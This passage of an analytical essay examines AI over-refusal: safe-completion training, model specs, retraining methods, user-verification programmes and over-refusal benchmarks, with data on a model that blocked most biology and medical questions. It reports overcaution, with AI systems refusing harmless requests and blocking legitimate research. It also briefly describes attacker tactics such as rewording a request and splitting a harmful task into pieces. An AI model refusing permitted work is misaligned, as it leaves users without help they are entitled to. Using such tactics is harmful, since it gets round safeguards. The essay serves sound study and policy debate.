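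Safe-completion training doesn't always give users more information. When GPT-5 received the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A licensed pyrotechnician would have got more from o3. The method removes the need to guess who is honest, but only by withholding the same details from everyone. Some later work accepts that limit and tries only to improve the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a way to steer a model so that it still refuses but does so more explanatorily and constructively.

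### What the companies have written about over-caution

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that people should be able to explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quoted a stronger line from the same version of the spec, that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

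OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values, minimising harm, means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

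Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's new warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks "paternalism or worse". The warning is more about overruling users than refusing them, but much over-caution does overrule them. The model may point out consequences the user has missed or offer a safer alternative, but the user decides. OpenAI left its absolute prohibitions unchanged. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious fault in guidance for precise limits, which are only useful if the model can apply them to difficult cases.

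In January, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risk of too much caution is "just as real" as the risk of causing harm. Their list of faults includes refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm, judging a request by its superficial features, giving poor medical answers out of excessive caution, and giving watered-down help without telling the user why. Yet five months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its block on biology and, at first, hidden limits on help with AI development.

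Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It imposed the broad block because such attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

The constitution allows for precise limits. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best response to all of them. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably tell them. But some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. It should also refuse to provide real help towards a biological weapon, even when the user is probably doing vaccine research.

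That reasoning justifies refusing a vaccine researcher's most dangerous requests, but not refusing to help a student with biology homework. Askell and colleagues intend their absolute prohibitions to decide only a few "flagrant" cases, and a block on almost all biology goes far beyond those. Blocking the other cases was a practical compromise that doesn't follow from the company's principles.

The constitution guides Claude itself, while the biology block is a separate classifier. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. Anthropic can train Claude to answer generously partly because it has a strict filter outside the model. That arrangement is sensible, but it doesn't help users when the filter stops their questions from reaching Fable 5.

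### Training models to make fewer mistaken refusals

Two methods published in 2026 try to stop models refusing harmless requests that merely sound harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add a stage before the usual safety training. They start from a rough rule about what happens when a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt *x*:

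change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Here *x′* is another prompt, and *K* measures how similarly the model's training treats the two prompts. If the Python question is close to a question about killing a person, learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues therefore reduce the similarity first.

The researchers took 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 500 prompts that really are harmful. They then used contrastive learning to move the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, pushing hardest on the pairs with the most similar representations. They changed only the layers up to roughly the middle of the network. Next, they gave the model ordinary safety training on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe replies.

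Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, change the refusal examples instead. A typical example opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. To test whether the apology was teaching models to react to alarming words, Kim and Kim trained models on the apology alone, the explanation alone, or both, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones.

The table compares each method with standard safety training on the same model. For Kim and Kim, the last column uses the harmful test set where safety fell more.

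| Method and model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused or answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% → 71% | 98% → 94% |
| Kim and Kim, Mistral-7B | 49% → 75% | 100% → 94% |

These are large gains for a small loss of safety, though not always a negligible one. In the last row, the model went from complying with no harmful requests to complying with 6% of them. On jailbreak tests, Kim and Kim's explanation-only models did about as well as the standard ones.

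Lu and colleagues checked whether the extra stage was necessary by adding the same harmless prompts directly to the safety training data. That raised the share of harmless prompts Qwen2.5-7B answered to only 53%, so much of the improvement came from the contrastive stage. After that stage, however, Llama-3-8B scored five percentage points lower on a set of difficult science questions, and when another model compared answers to general instructions, it chose those from the standard version slightly more often.

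When Kim and Kim put a harmless stock phrase, "Thank you for asking!", in front of every explanation, the Llama model answered only 44% of the harmless requests, almost as few as with the apology, so the repetition seems to matter as well as the wording. Specific explanations helped most. A model that learned from explanations naming the act, such as counterfeiting money, answered 80% of the harmless requests, compared with 66% for one whose explanations mentioned only "this kind of behavior".

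Both studies used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters in the main tests. More importantly, their test questions are clearly harmless to anyone who understands them. Better understanding will stop a model from refusing the Python question, but it won't settle how to handle the orthopoxvirus grant application, whose wording fits either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The methods also retrain the model, while Fable 5's block came from a classifier, but Anthropic's August update followed a similar idea and unblocked much the same kind of question.

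### When the tools are not ready

A developer can set a precise limit only if it can distinguish what the limit allows from what it forbids. Jang acknowledges this when she credits better technical tools, and OpenAI was still improving its detection of hateful uses when it relaxed the rule on symbols. A company that launches a model before such tools exist has to choose between a crude filter and a permissive one.

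Anthropic can't say that no such tools existed in June 2026, because OpenAI had published safe-completion training ten months earlier. Yuan and colleagues also note that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both more helpful and within policy. But these tools may not have been reliable enough. In the human review of the controlled models, reviewers judged about one in ten safe-completion answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. Most of the prompts weren't about biology, so this isn't an estimate of how often a model would reveal harmful information about pathogens. But a failure rate anywhere near that would be far too high for a subject in which one answer could contribute to an epidemic.

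Jang would presumably reply that companies learn by releasing things. She writes that updating a policy after real-world feedback "isn't failure", and that this is the purpose of releasing models in stages. That approach suits images, where people complain about mistakes and the company can correct them. But it is a poor way to set limits on help with weapons, because an attacker who gets useful help won't report it, and the first sign of a mistake might be an outbreak.

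A better reply is that a precise limit doesn't have to cover the whole subject. Laboratory results and coursework are easy to recognise as harmless, and Anthropic exempted them within about two months of launch. It could have allowed these from the start and kept virology blocked. Anthropic says better safeguards would have delayed the whole model, but whether that justifies leaving out these exemptions depends on how long they alone would have taken. If they needed only a couple of weeks' work, Anthropic should have added them before launch.

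### Attackers who work in steps

A partial answer may still help someone who asks for the rest elsewhere. In safe-completion training, each answer gets its own reward, and answers were also graded separately in the tests. Ten answers could each fall below the threshold for making harm materially easier but together go well above it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related tactic, in which a user starts with a legitimate-sounding pretext and moves the model from general discussion towards quantities, tools and code. Their method discourages the model from giving those details, but they don't report a test in which an attacker combines many permitted answers.

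Defenders of precise limits can point out that yes-or-no refusals are no better here. An attacker got everything from o3 by rewording a single request, and would at least have to work harder with GPT-5. Askell and colleagues suggest that choosing a policy for everyone who might send a message can also help Claude deal with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This is plausible within one conversation, where the model has access to the earlier pieces. It doesn't help if the attacker spreads the pieces across several accounts or companies. The developer therefore also has to monitor accounts, but it can monitor only its own.

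A deeper problem with treating detail as the danger is that trained teams may not need it. A novice may grasp the general idea of a weapon but lack the procedure. A trained team may be able to work out the procedure but lack a rare expert's judgment about which approach is worth trying, which is the kind of help Anthropic feared Fable 5 could give. A few general sentences could supply that judgment. OpenAI's policy counts ideas as a possible form of help, so a model could withhold them too. But a model that withholds both details and promising ideas from everyone who asks about virology has little left to offer a virologist, and its precise limit starts to look like a ban on the subject.

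## The case for restricting by user rather than by topic

The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic gives this as an example of how hard it is to tell helpful from harmful biology. A chemist doing similar work today might send Fable 5 the same question as someone who wanted the toxin for a weapon. No filter can separate two requests with the same wording, so a developer that wants to answer only the chemist has to know who is asking.

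### Four classes of cybersecurity request

Anthropic explained this reasoning most fully for cybersecurity, after Fable 5 returned to the public in July 2026. Anthropic sorts requests into four classes.

| Class | Two examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing code that exploits a weakness | Block it for now |
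| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding weaknesses that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; analysing security logs | Allow it |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, but defenders use some of them too. For example, defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, which Anthropic forbids because it is so common in real attacks.

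High-risk dual use is the everyday work of security professionals whom companies hire to attack their systems. These testers break in, gain extra privileges and move from machine to machine as a criminal would, but with the owner's permission. A user could paste a signed contract into the conversation, but a classifier can't check with the client that it is genuine. Anthropic therefore expects to block this work until it has "better controls to limit access to known good actors". A more accurate classifier wouldn't be enough to end the block, because Anthropic would still need a way to check users.

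### What a check on users changes

The rule for weighing a miss against a wrong block shows why checking users helps. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people send the same dual-use request and 10 of them are malicious. A check on users passes 90% of the legitimate senders and 5% of the malicious ones.

| Group | Legitimate | Malicious | Chance that a request is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
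| Everyone, before the check | 9,990 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who pass | 8,991 | 0.5 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 9.5 | about 1 in 106 |

If letting a malicious request through does 5,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious. Without the check, that means blocking all 10,000 requests. The check lets the developer answer nearly 9,000 legitimate requests, though an average of 0.5 malicious requests also get through.

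If a miss does 100,000 times as much harm, however, the developer should still block the people who passed the check. Answering them would make sense only if the check stopped slightly more than 99% of malicious senders, instead of 95%. A check that is good enough for penetration testing may therefore be too weak for virology.

### The schemes

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, was the most selective. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, and then Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that secure the world's most critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the purpose was to give them time to fix weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. HLTH (2026) reported that selected biology researchers also had access when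 Mythos 5 launched in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that anyone who uses a Mythos model must by default let Anthropic keep the data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

The Cyber Verification Program is open to many more people. It originally offered one level of access to the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as follows.

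| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a weakness is real | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Testing critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

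The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Members accept data retention. By default, they may work only on their own organisation's systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval. For the upper two tiers, organisations also have to run background checks on staff and use devices the organisation controls. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place.

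Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic opened after promising them trusted access in August. Life science professionals who qualify can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". The program doesn't include Fable, but members don't need it, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The 30-day retention rule also applies to Mythos in this program. Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers keep an existing exemption from the rule for now, but mentions no exemption for life scientists, whose unpublished drug designs may be just as sensitive.

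OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, it covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking that a patch works. Members of the lower of its two tiers, Blue, get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without the higher tier, Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red access and a further approval.

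Individuals who want Daybreak must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must also pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They have to sign in with a physical security key, and a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

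### Waiting, documents and data

These demands can anger users, as techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) shows. The author, a senior product engineer, had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product under development. It found a simple flaw, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. The engineer looked up the verification programme and objected to waiting several working days, handing over a passport, giving up any exemption from data retention, and possibly being refused anyway.

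Some of this is overstated. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and companies that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. But the engineer's basic complaint is sound, and the right remedy is a better classifier, not verification. Anthropic's own classes treat fixing a simple weakness in one's own code as benign, so nobody should need to verify their identity to do it. The engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against the product, and whether to allow that request does depend on who is asking.

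Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges as proof of identity. It says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that contracts allow its partners to use them only for verification and fraud prevention. The contracts can't rule out a leak.

Data retention is harder to give up, because vetting members before admitting them can't show what they do afterwards. Anthropic could search its contractors' unfiltered chats, which The Next Web reported on, only because it had the transcripts. But security teams are especially reluctant to leave a list of unrepaired weaknesses on someone else's computers. Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would keep the data in the customer's own systems and run automated monitoring there. That looks like an improvement, but it isn't yet generally available.

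Verification also adds a new source of error. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks, removed access from the affected Blue members and apologised. It told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

Approved members still have some requests blocked. OpenAI warns that its systems may stop requests that seem too ambiguous to complete safely, which brings back some of the guesswork that verification should have removed. In a September letter about the cybersecurity programme, Anthropic (2026) offered members a form for reporting mistaken blocks and repeated that ransomware development stays blocked whatever their status.

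### Who can't get in

A freelance penetration tester does work that counts as high-risk dual use, but Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, which doesn't cover it. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a weakness. Otherwise it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of a recent job. An established firm can put that together in an afternoon, but a new one may be unable to, even if its founders are honest.

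These rules exist because a criminal can register a company in a day but has more trouble producing a year of history and a client's reference. The features that make such evidence hard to fake also make it hard for newcomers to get, so a developer can't make the check much easier for them without also helping impostors.

Other people can't get access because of cost or location. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme isn't available on the free plan, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscriptions for scientists, free or at 15 dollars a month. The company is also giving 35 million dollars in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Both measures help with cost, but a cheap subscription doesn't lift any blocks, so a scientist at a poor institution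 still has to pass the same check.

Anthropic's more interesting reply is to give customers results instead of access to the model. Its Claude Security product has Mythos 5 scan a customer's code and return a list of weaknesses with suggested repairs. The customer never gives Mythos instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Security companies are building similar tools on the model, and these could protect a hospital that would never apply for verification itself. This works because a repair is much more useful to the owner than to an attacker. Biology offers fewer such cases because the result itself can be dangerous, as when a researcher asks for a redesigned toxin.

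### People who pass the check and shouldn't

An attacker can steal a trusted member's account instead of applying for their own. OpenAI's physical keys are a good defence because a fake sign-in page can collect a password but not a piece of hardware. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived API keys, the codes that let software reach the model, because anyone who copies a key can use it.

Neither measure stops members from misusing their own access or lending it to others. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the checks verified the organisation and not the individual user, and that preventing misuse would require profiling users as well. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access still applies to every user in the organisation, and an administrator can't restrict it to the security staff. The higher tiers limit organisations to 75 or 25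 users, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it is back within the limit.

A real professional who has bad intentions, or whose employer does, is much harder to catch. An ID check on the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse report would have confirmed their names and perhaps their institutes, but not whether their work served a weapons programme. The check might still have kept them out because of their links to regions Anthropic doesn't serve. But a state programme could recruit a respected laboratory in a country Anthropic does serve.

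OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards. This position is sensible for cybersecurity, where most single mistakes are survivable. It is less reassuring for biology, because the state-backed teams that led Anthropic to block the subject so broadly are also the people most able to supply convincing credentials.

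### The company as judge

An earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page gives Anthropic's grounds for refusing an organisation. They include the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. That last test is meant to address the problem of the respected laboratory, but it also means an honest researcher can be refused because of what their government might do.

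Being a scientist doesn't settle whether a user should have access. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked researchers on suspicion, because their use "could support" weapons development. A company that waited for proof would act too late to prevent anything, but some of the people it cuts off on suspicion will be innocent.

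Anthropic also helps decide which drug researchers may use its best model while working on drugs itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company now does its own laboratory work. This conflict of interest is a problem even if Anthropic has never turned away a rival, because a rejected applicant cannot check the reason.

An independent appeal would deal with much of this. At present, an organisation that Anthropic rejects from the cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

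Anthropic shares the decision with the US government for Specialized Access. The government brings expertise and some outside scrutiny, but it also has its own foreign policy. If Anthropic had had users' passports on file, it might have kept serving Americans when the government barred foreign nationals from its best models in June. Identity checks would make such an order less disruptive and therefore easier to issue.

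### An end to the ban, or a permanent one for everyone else

These schemes lift the ban for the people they admit, and the number admitted has grown. Anthropic at first gave access to a small group of chosen organisations, but within six months it had a programme in which an individual researcher with a paid plan can apply to use Mythos for defensive work.

The schemes make it easier for the developer to keep the ban for everyone else. In the invented example, a request from outside the scheme was more than nine times as likely to be malicious as one from the general public, because most of the honest senders had joined the scheme. The effect is smaller if many honest people never apply, but it always makes blocking outsiders look better justified. The loudest critics also tend to be professionals, and the developer hears fewer complaints once they have access.

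Anthropic is also moving towards restricting by user. Now that it can check who is asking, it has opened high-risk security work to approved members only, and its August plan for professional biology was similar.

Verification may also spread to work that didn't need it before. In July, Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers were not meant to block benign uses such as taking malware apart to see how it works. By October, it was warning that classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, and inviting professionals affected by this to apply for verification. This could be an ordinary safety margin rather than a change of policy. But a developer has less reason to fix a classifier that blocks legitimate work if the affected users can apply for verification instead.

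Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses only if other widely available models couldn't easily find them. As those models improve, the block covers fewer weaknesses, and ordinary users regain that help without verifying their identity. Anthropic hasn't tied its blocks on penetration testing or virology to what other models can do, so those could stay in place for unverified users long after the same help is available elsewhere.

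## How much legitimate use a category ban blocks

A category ban is harder to justify the more harmless requests it blocks. Researchers usually measure this by writing harmless questions that sound dangerous, sending them to a model and counting how many it refuses. They developed this method to study refusal training, well before Fable 5 appeared, and its results need careful interpretation when a developer has blocked a subject on purpose.

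### Tests for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some contain a word with two meanings, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and some ask how to do something violent in a video game. A model that answered everything would score perfectly on these, so the researchers added 200 unsafe questions that closely match the safe ones. They read every reply and sorted it by hand as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal. A reply is a partial refusal if, for example, it warns against killing time at an airport but then suggests ways to pass the time there.

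Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions with an obviously safe setting, such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of 25. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it answered even the most unsafe ones.

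Many of Llama 2's refusals came from its system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model. Without them, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. Meta stopped recommending the instructions after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others.

A set of 250 handwritten questions is small, and new models soon answered nearly all of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write a larger set. A lightly restricted model produced harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that should be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. This gave 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, plus 600 harmful prompts for comparison. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% of the 80,000, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

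Cui and colleagues also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that the vote had passed as safe but at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. They compared 32 models on these and on the harmful prompts. The models that refused the most harmful prompts also tended to refuse the most safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Most of the models had become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors, although the later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused fewer harmful ones.

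The researchers chose the hard prompts because models had refused them, so refusal rates on those prompts don't show how often ordinary users are refused. Some of the refusals may also be correct. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is up to about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard subset contains, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than safe ones.

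By 2026 the older tests had become too easy for commercial models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reports how often six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused prompts from several public test sets. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six, counting only refusals the models wrote themselves.

| Test set of harmless prompts | Prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
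|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0% | 1.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

When every model scores above 97%, a test can no longer separate a cautious model from one with good judgement. XSTest can still catch problems in small research models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses it and OR-Bench to check that a new training method doesn't cause over-refusal in models of up to 3 billion parameters. But a commercial model's good score on XSTest shows only that it can recognise harmless meanings of words like "coke", which is little evidence of how it handles a virologist's requests.

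Jordan also lists how often Anthropic's classifiers blocked prompts to Opus 5, separately from the model's own refusals. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the classifiers blocked 17.4% and the model refused 6.2%. Counting only the model's refusals would have missed nearly three quarters of the prompts that were wrongly blocked or refused.

### Learned caution and deliberate breadth

Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", where a model reacts too strongly to particular words or phrases. For example, "kill" often appears in harmful requests, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign and refuse a question about killing weeds.

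Lu and colleagues saw this during training. By the time two of their models were refusing more than 90% of harmful prompts, they were also refusing more than 20% of the harmless lookalikes. A smaller model had about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form in the early and middle stages of training. The researchers' own method aims to reduce the similarity between harmful prompts and their lookalikes. Under ordinary safety training, that similarity stayed high throughout, so the model learned to refuse without learning to tell the two groups apart.

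Better training can correct this kind of mistake, and several methods already reduce it. A deliberately broad classifier, however, blocks harmless requests because the developer designed it to. If the developer defines the forbidden subject as biology, a perfect classifier will block every question about natural selection. Making the classifier more accurate would block more harmless questions, because it would catch those it used to miss. The only remedy is to change the definition of the forbidden subject, as Anthropic did in August when it rewrote its classifier's rules.

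A tester can easily confuse these causes because the refusals look alike. Anthropic tells developers that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both return the stop signal "refusal". A separate field identifies the classifier responsible, if there was one. Anyone who counts refusals without reading that field won't know whether the model needs retraining or the company needs to change its policy.

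*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, written under a pseudonym, describes a small outside test of a deliberately broad block in June 2026. The test put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
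| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, but Fable 5 blocked some, including one about natural selection among giraffes that contained no alarming words. The author calls the blocks a "mis-fire", partly because Fable 5 blocked more questions on school biology than on virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be chance. Anthropic had also announced that it was blocking most biology and chemistry, so the classifier was largely working as designed, and any fault lay in the decision about how much to block.

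### Fable 5 on medical questions

The most detailed count of what the launch version blocked comes from a July 2026 paper by Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Fable 5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5 the same eight sets of medical questions, four of text and four with images. They marked the answers against fixed keys and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

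| Test set | What it asks for | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answers to medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Answers to specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench | A rare disease that fits a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Answers to specialist questions about clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
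| PathVQA | Short answers about images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Short answers about radiology images | 429 | 0% |

The three comparison models refused between 0.0% and 0.4% of the questions in each text set. Two of those models were also made by Anthropic, so the blocking must have come from something new in Fable 5, not from the company's general approach to medical questions.

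These rates measure what users lost during the broad block. They don't describe Fable 5 since Anthropic's August update, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

Anyone who counted the refusals as wrong answers would have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at medicine than the models it replaced.

| Test set | Fable 5, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5, answered questions only | Comparison models |
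|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |

The comparison on answered questions isn't quite fair, because it sets Fable 5's score on the questions it answered against the other models' scores on all questions. If Fable 5 had refused mainly hard questions, leaving them out would inflate its score. On MedQA, however, it seems to have refused mainly easy ones. It missed 258 questions, 222 by refusing and 36 by answering wrongly, and the other three models all got the same 215 of those right. So every other model correctly answered at least 179 of the questions Fable 5 refused. On the other two sets, the missed questions were more often hard for every model, so Fable 5's lead there may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

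Most of the refusals on MedQA were for basic science questions. Questions from the first stage of the US licensing exam, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the refusals but only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. This means Fable 5 refused about 30% of first-stage questions and 3% of the rest. The specialist questions with images showed the same pattern. So a question about how a drug acts on a cell was much more likely to trigger the block than a question about which drug to give a patient.

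Anthropic said it blocked "almost all" biology queries. That matches the results for the 15 high-school questions in the June test, but Fable 5 answered most medical exam questions, including most of those on basic science. Users could not have worked out from the announcement which questions it would answer.

### The rare diseases

RareBench shows this unpredictability most clearly. Each case is a list of symptoms, and the model has to name the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and gave usable answers to six. The other models refused none, and their first guess was correct in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases, which is enough to be useful to a doctor who can't find a diagnosis.

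The original prompt told the model that it was a clinical decision support system helping a specialist. Okonkwo and colleagues thought this role might be causing the refusals, so they resubmitted all 1,115 refused cases with a prompt that only described a patient and asked for diagnoses. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them, or 90.7%. Its first guess was right in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered. No other model did as well on the full set, but the 104 cases that got past the block may have been easier than the rest.

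Even the small improvement from plain wording is uncertain, because the researchers sent each version of each question only once. They didn't resend the original wording to see whether Fable 5 would answer some cases on a second attempt. Fable 5 was also inconsistent on similar cases. One part of the collection had three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

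The study also breaks the refusals down by the source of the cases. These figures add up to 1,011 refusals out of 1,115, which matches the second run, although the study presents them as results for the original prompt. If they come from the second run, plain wording made almost no difference for one large group. Fable 5 still refused 622 of 624 cases from a collection of inherited metabolic disorders, many of them severe childhood diseases. In the second-smallest collection, it refused only 40 of 82 cases, and those it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The researchers tested other explanations, including the length of the symptom list and any mention of early death, but none accounted for the pattern.

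Okonkwo and colleagues leave open whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals. They note that the questions look nothing like the dangerous virus research Anthropic used as its example, and that none of the refused questions went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had described such a fallback.

Anthropic's documents largely remove both doubts. Anthropic said at launch that it would block most biology and chemistry requests, and a list of symptoms is clearly related to biology. The researchers used the API, which lets other software use the model, and a blocked request there gets no fallback unless the customer has set one up. Anthropic's sample refusal for developers has an empty answer under Fable 5's name, and the researchers usually received the same. The broad classifier is therefore the most likely cause. The field that names the classifier would have settled the question,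 but the researchers don't list it among the data they logged.

Users lose less when a blocked question falls back to Opus 4.8, as in Anthropic's apps, than when it is refused, as in the API. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on MedQA. If it had answered the 222 refused questions at that rate, the combined score would have been about 96%, so a student revising in the app would have lost almost nothing in accuracy. The loss could be larger on rare diseases, where Opus 4.8's first guess was right only 27.4% of the time, leaving more room for a better model to help. Fable 5 answered too few of those cases to estimate how much larger.

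### How an average can hide a ban

At launch Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That seems hard to square with a model that refused 99.4% of rare-disease cases, but both figures can be right. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology and the safeguards block 90% of those. The overall rate is

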